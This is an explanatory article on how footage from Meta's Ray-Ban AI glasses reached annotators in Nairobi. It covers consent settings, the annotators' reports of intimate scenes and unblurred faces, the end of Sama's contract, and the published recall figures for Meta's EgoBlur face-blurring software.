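# Failures of the privacy filters on Meta Ray-Ban glasses footage used to train AI

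## How images from the glasses reach a human reviewer

Ray-Ban Meta glasses, made by Meta and the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, have a small camera, microphones and speakers in the frame. The wearer can take photos and videos, and can ask an assistant called Meta AI about what the camera is pointing at. Some of the images that Meta AI receives go to annotators, who label and check them so that an AI system can learn from them. Meta says it filters this material first, for example by blurring faces. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into the work of contractors in Kenya, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026). The contractors worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, and told the reporters that they had seen intimate footage and that the blurring sometimes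 failed.

Meta released its first camera glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, in 2021 at $299, according to Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues*. The Ray-Ban Meta model followed in autumn 2023. The glasses were a niche product until recently. EssilorLuxottica reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to iDrop News' *The Price of Privacy*.

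### Button captures, visual queries and Live AI

Most of what the glasses record never comes near an annotator, and the reason lies in how the recording starts.

The simplest case is a photo or video that the wearer takes with the button on the frame. *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains that the file stays on the glasses until it moves to the wearer's phone, and that the Meta AI app, which the wearer needs to set up the glasses, imports it automatically by default. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* states that neither Meta nor its subcontractors view these files, and that Meta does not train AI on them.

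A visual query is a question to Meta AI that needs a picture, such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" The glasses take the picture and send it to Meta's servers, where the assistant works out an answer. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* explained in August 2026 that Meta keeps a copy of the picture, but it does not appear in the wearer's camera roll. The wearer may therefore have no picture to remind them what they sent.

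During a Live AI session, the wearer has a continuous conversation with the assistant while the glasses send video. The camera and microphone stay active throughout, according to SAN's *You’re not the only one seeing what you record*. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a sheet of answers for shop staff, adds that the wearer has to start the session and that the recording light on the frame stays lit until the session pauses or ends. The video also captures anyone who walks into the room during the session.

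UploadVR reports that reviewers can see material from visual queries and Live AI, but nothing captured with the button. This matches Meta's statement to Engadget that media stays on the user's device unless the user shares it with Meta or others. The distinction is less clear in two cases.

Cloud storage is one way images reach Meta. If the wearer switches on a setting that Meta has called both "cloud processing" and "cloud media", ordinary photos and videos also go to Meta's servers, where they stay for 30 days. Some features, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice command, require this setting. MacRumors (2025) wrote in April 2025 that Meta could use such files to improve its services. Meta has since told Engadget that it does not train AI on the content of users' photos and videos, whatever the cloud setting. The US privacy policy that took effect on 21 October 2025 fits this later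 statement better. In it, Meta (2025) gives "additional photo and video features" as the purpose of cloud processing, and mentions improving its AI models only in connection with the Meta AI service.

The other is a recording that the wearer starts by voice, with "Hey Meta, start recording". EFF counts this as an AI feature and writes that the footage goes to Meta. MacRumors wrote that Meta keeps the spoken command and its transcript, but gets the video only if cloud processing is on or the wearer then asks the assistant about it. The Sunglass Hut sheet supports MacRumors' account, which is probably correct. It states that Meta does not develop AI with gallery photos and videos, expressly including those captured by voice command. But the policy gives no such assurance. Under it, Meta processes media whenever the wearer "interact[s] with the Meta AI service", and a spoken "Hey Meta" could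 easily count as an interaction.

### How the glasses take a picture nobody asked for

A wearer who asks about a plant knows that the camera has photographed it, but much of the worry about the Swedish report concerned pictures the wearer did not know about. A change in the software is relevant to that worry.

When Meta began rolling out visual queries in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the question. The glasses would have taken an accidental picture only if they mistook some other sound for that whole phrase. Meta dropped the requirement in late 2024. The assistant now determines from the wording of a request whether it needs the camera, so "Hey Meta, translate this menu" is enough. UploadVR points out that if the glasses wrongly detect "Hey Meta" in a conversation or the sound of a television, they treat the next words as a request, and if those words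 sound like a question about something visible, they take a picture and send it. This still requires two errors in a row, but the second is now much easier to make because people often ask each other "what's that?"

The recording light also comes on when the assistant misunderstands the wearer and captures images. The light is on the front of the frame to warn bystanders, so it is much less useful for alerting the wearer to the mistake.

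UploadVR does not say how often this happens. Meta acknowledges the first of the two errors in its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), in force since 22 July 2025, where it calls these events "false wakes" and says it stores the resulting voice recordings. When its systems detect a false wake, Meta labels the recording and deletes it within 90 days of detection. Other recordings and transcripts, presumably including those from undetected false wakes, can be kept for up to a year. The notice is about voice and sets no deadline for deleting a picture that the glasses took during the same false wake.

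The voice activity log in the Meta AI app lists recordings, so wearers can see roughly how many there are and delete them. Engadget warned that the number would probably surprise readers, even those who seldom spoke to the assistant.

### Why people look at the pictures

An AI model that answers questions about images learns from examples for which people supply the right answers. Annotators label by hand what is in each image. They also check the assistant's responses. UploadVR describes contractors who rate some of these responses as useful or accurate, and a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished mentions workers who read transcripts to see whether the assistant had answered adequately.

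In the plant example, the assistant answers "basil", but an annotator sees mint in the picture and marks the answer wrong. A single correction helps little, but with thousands of them Meta's engineers can see where the model fails and train the next version.

Meta explains the purpose of human review most fully in its voice notice. It gives the example of a reviewer checking whether the glasses played the next song after the command "Hey Meta, next song", and adds that reviewers are particularly helpful with interactions that machines are likely to misinterpret. Meta does not say there whether it chooses pictures for review on the same principle. If it does, annotators would see a disproportionate number of dark, tilted and cluttered pictures, which are also the ones in which software has the most trouble finding a face.

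A filter can remove only so much from an image, because the annotator has to see enough of it to judge the assistant's answer. If a wearer holds up a letter and asks what it says, nobody can check the answer if software has blurred the letter. This most exposes wearers who are blind or have low vision, for whom Meta has heavily promoted the glasses and who may depend on the assistant to read their post. Engadget sensibly advised keeping the AI features away from documents with personal details, but for these wearers that means giving up much of the glasses' usefulness.

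### Where the filter sits, and what it has to get right

A picture from a visual query goes from the glasses to Meta's servers and, if Meta selects it for human review, then to an annotator's screen. Meta told the BBC that it filters the data before contractors examine it, with measures such as blurring faces, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. UploadVR also mentions number plates. Meta told Engadget, more cautiously, that it takes steps to filter the data and "to help prevent identifying information from being reviewed". These statements cover only what the reviewer sees, not the copy on the server, which the assistant needs in a usable state to answer the query.

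Meta says in the voice notice that it changes the pitch of audio recordings when reviewers listen to them. The words stay the same, so reviewers can still hear a name or address that someone says aloud.

Blurring a face takes two steps. First, a face detector, a model that locates faces in an image without identifying the people, draws a box around each face it finds. Then the software alters the pixels inside each box until the details are gone. The second step is easy and rarely the problem, but if the detector misses a face, the software leaves that face unblurred.

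Engineers describe a detector's errors with two numbers. In a street photo with ten faces, for example, a detector might draw twelve boxes, nine around real faces and three around a poster, a clock and a patch of brickwork.

- **Recall** is the share of the faces present that the detector found. Here it is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The tenth person is in plain view.
- **Precision** is the share of the boxes that really held a face. Here it is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Three harmless patches of the picture are blurred for no reason.

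Engineers can usually trade precision against recall. If they set the detector to draw a box even when its confidence is low, recall rises and precision falls. Recall matters far more for privacy, because a missed face exposes a person, while a needless blur only makes an annotator's work slightly harder. But a company that wants useful training pictures has some reason to care about precision too. Meta's statements to the BBC and Engadget include neither figure.

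A face detector needs much higher recall for video than for still images. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so a detector that finds a given face in 99% of them leaves it uncovered in about three, and an annotator can pause the clip on any of these. If misses occurred at random, the chance of at least one uncovered frame would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice, misses come in runs, because a face that is in shadow in one frame is usually still in shadow in the next. A fully covered clip is therefore more likely than the calculation suggests, but any exposure tends to last longer.

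Even a filter with perfect recall would not anonymise the footage. Anonymising data means changing it so that nobody in it can be identified by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If the filter blurred all ten faces in the street photo, a colleague may still recognise one of the people by a tattoo, a work uniform or the front door behind them. Blurring faces also doesn't hide a bank card on the table.

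### What a wearer could refuse before September 2026

In the spring of 2026, accounts differed on whether wearers had agreed to human review of their footage. UploadVR wrote that there was "no ability to opt out" of it. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, *Fortune*, 27 March 2026) described the people whose footage reached reviewers as users who "opt into data sharing for AI training purposes". In April, Meta told the BBC, as carried by MyJoyOnline, that humans review AI content to improve the product, "for which we get clear user consent". CPO Magazine reported a narrower claim from Meta, that Sama received a video only when the user had asked a related question and explicitly allowed the upload.

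The Swedish reporters declined to share extra data with Meta, examined the network traffic, and found that they could not turn the AI processing off. A test like this can show that data is sent to Meta's servers, but not what happens to it there, including whether a person ever looks at a given picture. EFF agrees that the data leaves the glasses, saying that none of the AI features runs locally.

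Meta's own documents explain most of the disagreement, because several settings had similar names and did quite different things.

The reporters appear to have declined the setting that Meta calls "Additional Data". Meta asks wearers to opt in to it during setup, and they can change the choice later. But Meta's October 2025 policy describes Additional Data as information such as analytics about how people use the device. A separate sentence, with no opt-in attached, covers pictures sent to the assistant. It allows Meta to use media and voice recordings from the Meta AI service to improve its products, "including the Meta AI service and the models that power it". *Fortune*'s description probably conflates the two, and a wearer who refused Additional Data at setup could reasonably have thought they had refused this kind of use too.

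These practices predate 2026. When visual queries worked only in the US and Canada, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that images shared with the assistant might be used to improve it, according to PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice*. Meta changed the default in the spring of 2025. PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025) reported that Meta told owners in an email of 29 April that it was switching on AI features, including "Meta AI with camera". After this caused alarm, a spokesperson said that photos stayed on the phone unless the user actively shared them with Meta AI. Around the same time, US owners lost the option of using the assistant without Meta storing their voice recordings. Owners in the EU kept that option, which Engadget attributes to stricter privacy law there.

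The table sets out what each choice did in the months before September 2026.

| Setting | What it governed | Effect on review of pictures sent to Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Data | Analytics about use of the glasses; off unless the wearer opted in | None under the policy |
| Cloud media (cloud processing) | Whether ordinary photos and videos also went to Meta's servers | None |
| Storage of voice recordings | Whether Meta kept the audio; a choice in the EU, none in the US | None; it concerned sound only |
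| Meta AI on or off | Whether the assistant worked at all | Off meant no new visual queries or Live AI sessions |

Only the setting in the last row, turning Meta AI off altogether, would have kept new pictures away from annotators. MacRumors recommended this in April 2025, telling owners to take photos manually instead. Its advice seems easiest to reconcile with the reporters' finding if owners could turn the assistant off but could not use it without Meta processing the data. EFF went through the app in March 2026 and told owners to disable Additional Data and cloud media, but it identified no setting that would prevent human review.

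So UploadVR was right about anyone who went on using the assistant. Meta's phrase "clear user consent" is accurate only if consent means accepting the terms and then asking a question, and the terms were hard to piece together. In the part of the October 2025 policy on wearables, Meta states that trained reviewers process voice recordings. For photos and video, the same part has only general language about improving products, so someone who read only that policy would have had to guess that people might look at their images. Meta discloses human review in the separate terms for Meta AI, where it reserves the right to review a user's interactions with its AIs and notes that "this review may be automated or manual (human)".

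The claim about explicit permission for each upload is even harder to reconcile with the documents. The policy describes no such step; using the assistant is enough. It also counts anything the microphones pick up when the wearer invokes the service "by mistake" as a voice interaction, although an accidental activation is not explicit permission. Bystanders had no setting to change and had never seen the terms.

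Wearers in Europe were only a little better off, despite their control over voice storage. The Sunglass Hut sheet confirms that Meta uses interactions with the assistant in the EU to improve its AI. In the UK version of the policy, in force since 12 October 2026, Meta describes the assistant as something wearers choose to turn on, and lets them choose whether their audio is stored. Meta may still use media and text transcripts to improve its AI. By then Meta had also added a setting that affects whether workers can review photos and videos from the glasses. Bell (2026) described this setting in *How to stop Meta training its AI models* on 25 September, seven months after the Swedish investigation.

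## What the Nairobi annotators reported and how Meta answered

Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten worked on their investigation with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026), which quotes the opening, credits the report to Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom. The report opens at the top of a Nairobi hotel, where the reporters met a nervous man who risked losing everything if his employer learned he was there.

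According to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*, the annotators, who were employed by Sama, had signed extensive non-disclosure agreements, worked in offices full of cameras and could not bring in personal phones. They told the reporters that anyone who asked questions risked losing their job. Some of these rules are reasonable, since an annotator with a phone could copy private pictures. But they also left the annotators with little way to prove what they said they had seen.

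The reporters spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and to former Meta employees in the United States. Some of the Sama employees may not have annotated glasses footage, since Sama had several contracts with Meta and also worked for other companies. TechCabal attributes the descriptions of sensitive footage to "several" workers, and even fewer may have seen the blurring fail.

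### What appeared on the annotators' screens

Labelling images and videos can require close attention. According to The Decoder, Meta produced training data for SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images, by having software propose outlines and human and AI annotators check and correct them. If the work on the glasses footage was similar, an annotator given a bedroom clip had to look closely enough to decide where the bed ended and the person began.

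Much of the footage showed ordinary household scenes. One annotator said it ranged "from living rooms to naked bodies". Annotators described people using the toilet, undressing, walking naked out of bathrooms and having sex. The Indian outlet Madhyamam quoted a worker as saying that someone had worn the glasses during sex. Other clips showed pornography the wearer was watching, or a bank card that had come into view. In *Fortune*, Gioino also mentions financial documents. In one clip, the wearer had left the glasses on a bedside table before his wife came in and undressed.

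The annotators mostly described video. A visual query sends a still picture, so the clips more likely came from Live AI sessions or from ordinary recordings that reached Meta some other way.

One annotator thought that the people filmed on the toilet or undressing did not know about it, because otherwise they would not have been recording. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Vienna privacy group NOYB, also told the reporters that the videos strongly suggested that users were unaware of the camera. This inference is fair for someone on the toilet but weaker for the sex scenes, because TechCabal mentions wearers who recorded themselves having sex, apparently on purpose. Even so, a couple can want such a recording without knowing that a stranger in Nairobi will label it. A brighter recording light would help wearers who have forgotten the camera, but it would not tell this couple who will see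 the footage.

Some of the conversations in the transcripts that annotators checked were about crimes, protests or sex. One annotator told the reporters that the conversations could include "very dark things". Contractors reviewed audio as well as footage, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*.

Transcripts can't be blurred, so the equivalent safeguard is redaction, in which software replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. Some evidence about redaction comes from another group of Meta contractors. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed Business Insider's interviews with four people who reviewed conversations with Meta AI through the contracting platforms Alignerr and Outlier. They said they saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other companies. Users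 had also sent the assistant selfies and explicit photos. The sample is small, and the chats came from services such as Facebook and Instagram, not from the glasses. But the assistant on the glasses is also called Meta AI, so there is some reason to doubt that Meta redacted wearers' transcripts thoroughly.

### Who said what about the blurring

The claims about the filter came from different people, and it is worth keeping them apart, as The Decoder does.

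- Former Meta employees in the US said that software automatically blurs faces in the annotation data. They also said that Meta does not intend sensitive data for AI training.
- Annotators in Nairobi said that the blurring did not always work, and that they could sometimes see faces it should have hidden.
- One former Meta employee explained why. "The algorithms sometimes miss," this person said, adding that some faces and bodies become visible, especially in difficult lighting.

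The explanation about lighting came from a former Meta employee, not a Sama annotator. An annotator can see that a face is uncovered but cannot know why, whereas a Meta employee might have known how the software behaved. However, the former employee may have been describing an older version.

The explanation is plausible. A face detector relies on patterns of light and dark, such as the shadows around the eyes and the edge of the nose. In a dim room, the picture has more noise and less contrast, and a moving head blurs. A window behind someone can turn their face into a silhouette. In each case, the detector's confidence may fall below the threshold at which it draws a box around the face.

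This is a particular problem for home footage, because people often undress and have sex in poor light. A detector can do well on average and still do badly on the footage that matters most. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the faces in the reviewed footage are in dim rooms, where the detector finds 80% of them, and that it finds 99% of the rest. It would miss just under 2% of faces overall but 20% of those in dim rooms, and about half of all the missed faces would be in those rooms.

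Later coverage often overstated the annotators' claim. Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers* says workers report that the blurring tools "often fail". The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* goes further, saying the footage "was not anonymised before review", and TechCabal wrote of "raw, unfiltered data". The Next Web is probably right in the strict sense of "anonymised", but it adds that workers could see faces, as if nothing had been blurred. This does not fit the testimony, because annotators who complained that some faces were visible must have been used to seeing others blurred.

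Some of the coverage erred in Meta's favour. In July, Fortune (2026) said a lawsuit over the glasses concerned sensitive footage "voluntarily shared by users". The annotator who talked about people on the toilet believed that users had not shared such footage voluntarily.

### What Meta said in reply

The newspapers asked Meta about the footage for two months without getting direct answers. PiunikaWeb quotes Meta as telling them that it handled media "according to the Meta AI Terms of Service and Privacy Policy". The reporters had already searched through several layers of the policy to find the part about human review. The policy also makes users responsible for not capturing sensitive content, according to PiunikaWeb, but they can do this only if they know the camera is on.

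In a further statement after the investigation came out, quoted by Gioino, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company sometimes has contractors review what people share with Meta AI, as other companies do. The spokesperson said, "This data is first filtered to protect people's privacy."

The spokesperson did not say how well the filter worked or deny that annotators sometimes saw faces. Taken literally, the statement is compatible with the annotators' testimony, since a filter that misses one face in fifty has still filtered the data. But an ordinary wearer who hears that Meta filters footage to protect their privacy will probably assume that a stranger cannot watch them undress.

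As examples of filtering, eWeek mentions blurred faces and UploadVR mentions number plates. Both identify people, and Meta's later statement to Engadget was also about identifying information. This suggests that Meta designed the filter to hide who someone is, not what they are doing. Meta was responding to a report about nudity, sex and bank cards, so it had good reason to mention a filter for any of these if it had one. It may have left one out because it was only giving examples, but the lack of any mention is some evidence that no such filter existed, at least for the material that Sama received.

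### Missed faces and content the filter never looked for

The annotators' accounts contain two kinds of failure. One is a miss, where a filter fails to detect something it was built to detect, as when a face detector overlooks a person in a dark room. The other is a gap, where nobody built the filter to detect the content, so it gets through even when the software works perfectly.

The table applies the distinction to what the annotators reported.

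| What reached the annotator | What perfect face blurring would have done | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable face | Hidden it | Miss |
| A naked body, or people having sex | Hidden the faces only | Gap, unless Meta also had a nudity filter |
| Someone using the toilet | Hidden the face only | Gap, unless Meta also filtered such scenes |
| A bank card or financial document | Nothing | Gap, unless Meta also filtered cards and documents |
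| A transcript of a private conversation | Nothing | Gap, unless Meta also redacted the text |

Most of the shocking details are in the lower four rows. Even if Meta had blurred every face, the annotators would still have watched people having sex. The investigation is therefore weaker evidence against Meta's face detector than it first seems, but it gives more reason to doubt that blurring faces is enough.

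Nudity is the hardest case to classify because of two remarks by former Meta employees. One of them, that Meta does not intend sensitive data for training, could mean that software looks for nudity and removes it before review, in which case the software missed the naked people in the footage. It could also mean that annotators were supposed to discard such clips, or that Meta had a policy but few means of enforcing it. In either of the last two cases, Meta could keep sensitive clips out of its training data and still show them to annotators, because someone has to look at a clip before rejecting it.

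The employee's other remark is that "certain faces and bodies become visible" in difficult light. This suggests that Meta had some kind of filter for bodies, since the software presumably hides them when it works. But the employee may have meant only that a person whose face is uncovered is exposed as a whole. One sentence is weak evidence for a body filter, and the annotators complained specifically about faces, so it seems slightly more likely that Meta had none.

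Meta's engineers could reduce misses by lowering the detector's threshold, tracking each face from one frame to the next, or holding back images that are too dark to check. None of these changes would close a gap in what the filter covers, such as nudity. For that, Meta would need a classifier, which is a model that sorts whole images into categories, and a rule to withhold anything it flags. Social networks have used such classifiers for years. Withholding the image also makes more sense than blurring part of it, because annotators don't need pictures of naked people to teach the assistant about everyday objects.

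Bank cards are harder to filter. Software can learn to recognise a card lying on a table, but Meta cannot hide all printed text, because annotators have to check what the assistant reads out. Meta could reasonably leave some shop signs and menus visible while blocking anything shaped like a payment card and any long string of digits, but it has not said that it does.

### What Meta has not disclosed

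Meta has confirmed that it had a filter that blurred faces. People outside the company would need to know some of the following to judge how well it worked.

- **The detector.** Meta has not named the model that finds faces in this footage, or said whether its engineers tested it on pictures from the glasses. A detector that does well on posed photographs may do much worse on a tilted view of a kitchen.
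- **The miss rate.** Meta has published no recall figure for the filter. A single average would not be enough, since poor light is where the former employee said it failed. A useful figure would also be broken down by angle, distance and skin tone.
- **The treatment of video.** Meta has not said whether the software follows a face from one frame to the next or examines each frame separately.
- **Other kinds of content.** Meta has not said whether it also looked for nudity, sex, bank cards, documents or computer screens before sending material to Sama.
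- **Transcripts.** It is unclear whether Meta removed names and other personal details from the text that annotators read.
- **Audits.** Meta has not said whether anyone, inside the company or outside it, regularly checked samples of the filtered footage, or what they found.

It is also unclear what annotators could do when they saw an uncovered face. The Next Web writes that they had no way to flag footage they thought was recorded without consent, and could not refuse the work without risking their jobs. The Next Web described the filter inaccurately, so this claim deserves some caution. If it is right, the company missed useful information, because annotators looked at the filter's output all day and a button for reporting uncovered faces would have shown Meta's engineers where the detector was failing.

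Meta could measure and publish the filter's miss rate without releasing any private images. Its staff could take a random sample of filtered images and count the blurred and unblurred faces. If the true miss rate were 2%, a sample containing 5,000 faces would usually give an estimate within about 0.4 percentage points of it. Staff would have to look at some private images, but annotators were already doing this.

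### How far the testimony can be trusted

There is good reason to believe that annotators saw intimate footage and that the blurring sometimes failed. The annotators saw the filtered footage and the former employee had worked for Meta, which made the filter, so it would be odd for both to invent the same fault. Meta has also confirmed that contractors review the material and that software is supposed to blur faces first.

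Agreement between news outlets adds much less evidence, because nearly all the coverage in March 2026 repeated the same investigation and so relied on the same set of interviews.

The annotators' anonymity weakens their account, though it is understandable given what they had signed. Readers cannot check which projects they worked on, when they saw the footage or whether they had a dispute with Sama. The newspapers also published none of the footage, so outsiders cannot tell whether a "visible" face was sharp and close to the camera or half-blurred and across a room. The lack of published footage does little to discredit the annotators, because they could not have brought a phone to work and publishing the clips would have exposed the people in them again.

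The biggest limitation of the testimony is that nobody gave a failure rate, and "sometimes" could describe a wide range of them. If an annotator saw 400 different faces in a working day, a filter that missed 10% of them would expose 40 people a day, and "sometimes" seems too mild a word for that. A filter that missed 1% would expose four a day. At 0.1%, it would expose about two in a five-day week, and an annotator would still remember them. The testimony is hard to reconcile with a filter that never fails, but it cannot show whether the filter misses one face in a hundred or one in a thousand.

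Several workers' accounts of intimate scenes also do not show that such clips were common, because a person who labels thousands of clips will remember a naked stranger and forget the ordinary footage of kitchens. The frequency of these clips matters for judging how many wearers were affected, but it matters less for judging the filter, which should never have let a clip of someone undressing reach an annotator.

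### How Meta ended Sama's contract

On 16 April 2026, less than seven weeks after the investigation came out, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi. Meta had ended a major contract, and Sama had tried without success to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Most of the affected employees had worked on the Meta programme, which included the glasses but was probably broader, since TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* calls it a "content and data annotation contract". So 1,108 is not a count of people who had seen footage from the glasses. The Next Web reports that the workers got six days' notice.

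Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but would not specify which ones. In a statement to the BBC, quoted by Madhyamam, Sama replied that it had consistently met the operational, security and quality standards its clients required, and that nobody had notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, said that Meta was retaliating against the workers for speaking out and that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". The Next Web writes that Meta did not respond to this allegation.

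The timing supports Wambalo's allegation but does not prove it. Annotators had talked to journalists about confidential work, and a client could see that as a security failure without meaning to punish anyone. But if Meta ended the contract because the workers had talked, they lost their jobs for talking, whatever reason Meta gave. Meta could have answered the allegation by naming the standard Sama failed to meet and the date it failed.

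Ending the contract with Sama, whatever the reason, did not fix the fault that the annotators had described. Meta said the data was filtered before contractors saw it, so an uncovered face was a failure of Meta's software, not of Sama's staff. Human review also continued after Sama left. In August, Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) still warned that contractors could review footage sent to Meta AI.

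On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors. If Sama kept any record of the faces that Meta's filter missed, it may now be difficult to recover.

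## EgoBlur, the blurring software Meta published for its research glasses

Meta has not described the filter it uses on Ray-Ban footage, but it has published another filter, EgoBlur, along with test results. EgoBlur finds and blurs faces and licence plates in video from Project Aria, research glasses that Meta launched in 2020 to record daily life from the wearer's point of view. Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023), who all worked at Meta, explain in *EgoBlur* how the company built the software and how many faces it misses.

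No known source shows that Meta runs EgoBlur on Ray-Ban footage, but there are two hints that it might. In *Project Aria accelerates AR and AI research*, Meta says it intends the software for consumer applications as well as research. EgoBlur also blurs faces and license plates, the same two things the Ray-Ban filter blurs, according to press reports. This match is weak evidence, because Google Street View and several driving datasets blur them too. EgoBlur does show what Meta's engineers could build and measure by 2023, more than two years before the Nairobi annotators' accounts appeared.

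### From a video frame to a blurred face

EgoBlur's face detector is a Faster R-CNN, a common type of neural network for locating objects. It first converts the picture into maps of visual features at several scales, so that it can detect both near and distant faces. It then proposes regions that might contain a face, adjusts each region's edges and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. A separate detector with the same design locates license plates.

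A face detector learns from images in which the faces are already marked. For EgoBlur, most of the marks came from another model. Raina and colleagues ran RetinaFace, an existing face detector, over a large collection of images and used its boxes as the right answers, which saved a great deal of labour. According to Meta's documentation for the first generation of *EgoBlur*, training used 23 million images and 790 million boxes. That averages 34 boxes an image, so either many of the images showed crowds or many of the boxes were doubtful.

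Because RetinaFace labelled the faces in the training data, any face it overlooked was treated as background, and EgoBlur could learn to overlook similar ones. EgoBlur still did better than RetinaFace on footage from the glasses, perhaps partly because Raina and colleagues trained it on a larger share of black-and-white images, which two of the Aria cameras produce. They had no good model for labelling licence plates, so people labelled more than 200,000 images by hand.

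The software discards any box that the detector scores below a confidence threshold, which the user can set. The *EgoBlur Demo* instructions for an early test version of the second release give a default of 0.1, but most of the sample commands set it to 0.9. Someone who copied those commands would blur far fewer faces than someone who kept the default. The *EgoBlur Demo* for version 2.0.1, released in April 2026, describes separate defaults for each Aria camera but doesn't list the values.

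The software next removes duplicate boxes, since a detector often draws several around one face. It divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result is above 0.3, it keeps the box with the higher score and drops the other. This usually removes duplicates, but it can also remove the box around a second person's face. For example, if two people are kissing, their boxes might be the same size and overlap by half their width. The shared area is then half a box and the total is one and a half boxes, which gives 0.33, so the software drops one of them. The remaining box covers only half of the other person's face.

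Users can also enlarge the boxes, and one sample command makes them 15% bigger. The software then applies a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If the blur is too weak, a face can look blurred to a person and still be recognisable to a machine. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) gave a face-recognition model lightly blurred faces along with the original pictures, and it matched about half of them correctly. Raina and colleagues do not say how strong EgoBlur's blur is.

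None of this takes much computing. Meta's *EgoBlur* team reports on its second-generation page that a two-megapixel colour image takes about 21 milliseconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, a ten-second clip of 300 frames would take six or seven seconds. Meta could feasibly run a detector like this more than once on each clip.

### How many faces and plates it found

Raina and colleagues tested the face detector on two very different collections, checking its results in both against boxes that people had drawn.

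EgoBlur found 99.8% of 259,656 faces from Casual Conversations v2, a Meta dataset of people from seven countries talking on camera. A harder test used 18,508 frames with 23,242 faces from the Aria Pilot Dataset, which was recorded with the research glasses. EgoBlur found 93.8% of those faces in colour footage and 89.9% in black and white. It therefore missed about one face in 500 when people talked to a camera, and about one in 16 in colour footage from the glasses.

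For the Aria footage, three annotators also labeled whether each face was dark, partly hidden or cut off, and a majority vote decided each label. The labels make it possible to see which of these conditions the missed faces had.

| Faces in the Aria test footage | Found in colour | Found in black and white |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Wearing glasses | 95.7% | 91.4% |
| Not facing the camera | 92.8% | 88.0% |
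| Partly hidden by something | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| In lighting that was too dark | 85.4% | 75.8% |
| Cut off | 43.0% | 50.2% |

The figures for dark scenes fit the former Meta employee's remark that the algorithms sometimes miss in difficult lighting. In colour images, EgoBlur missed about 15% of faces in dark scenes, more than twice its overall rate. It missed more than half of the faces that were cut off, typically by the edge of the picture. Glasses footage is likely to contain many cut-off faces, because the camera points wherever the wearer's head does. It is harder to identify someone from only a chin and mouth than from a whole face, but in a video the rest of the face may come into view a moment later.

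EgoBlur's results look very good across different groups of people. Its recall (the share of faces it found) stayed between 99.7% and 99.9% across ten skin tones. The recall of MediaPipe, another face detector, fell from 98.7% for the lightest tone to 96.6% for the darkest. EgoBlur's lowest recall for any age group was 99.2%, for people aged 70 to 75, and its recall for every gender category was at least 99.7%. Among countries, Vietnam had the lowest recall, at 99.0%, but that figure is based on only 392 faces.

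All of these comparisons come from the easier collection, where EgoBlur found nearly everyone, so there was little room for a gap between groups to appear. Raina and colleagues also call its performance on Aria footage consistent across groups, but the only groups they report there are those in the table, where recall ranges from 43% to 96%. They give no figures by skin tone for that footage, so readers can't tell from the results whether EgoBlur misses more dark-skinned people in dim rooms, the comparison that would matter most for footage of people's homes.

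Number plates were easier to detect. Meta's staff recorded more than 40 videos in the company's office car parks, at different times of day and from different angles, and labelled 56,561 frames. EgoBlur found 99.2% of plates in colour and 98.2% in black and white. But in the instructions for the current version, Meta warns that some plates in a video may stay unblurred because the detector's confidence is low, and says this is expected.

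Two details of the scoring make the recall figures higher than a user would see. Raina and colleagues counted a face as found if EgoBlur's box and the labeled box overlapped by at least half of the area they cover together, so a box could count even if it left a good part of the face uncovered. Their scoring program also normally counts every box the detector submits, up to a limit per picture, including those with low confidence scores. The figures are therefore probably close to EgoBlur's best possible recall, and a user who sets the confidence threshold to 0.9 should expect lower recall.

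The paper's precision figures for faces in the Aria footage are 0.895 in colour and 0.866 in black and white. These are averages over the whole range of thresholds, so they do not show that about one box in ten was a false alarm at any particular threshold.

### A newer version without published scores

The results above are for the first generation. Meta has since released EgoBlur Gen 2 for a newer model of the Aria glasses, under a licence that allows commercial use. According to Meta's *EgoBlur* documentation for this version, engineers started with the old face detector and trained it further on 250,000 images. Of these, 160,000 came from the new glasses, but they contained only 24,000 faces in total, so most had no face in them. Images without faces help a detector learn not to mistake objects such as door handles and lampshades for faces, but they do little to help it find a face in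 an awkward position.

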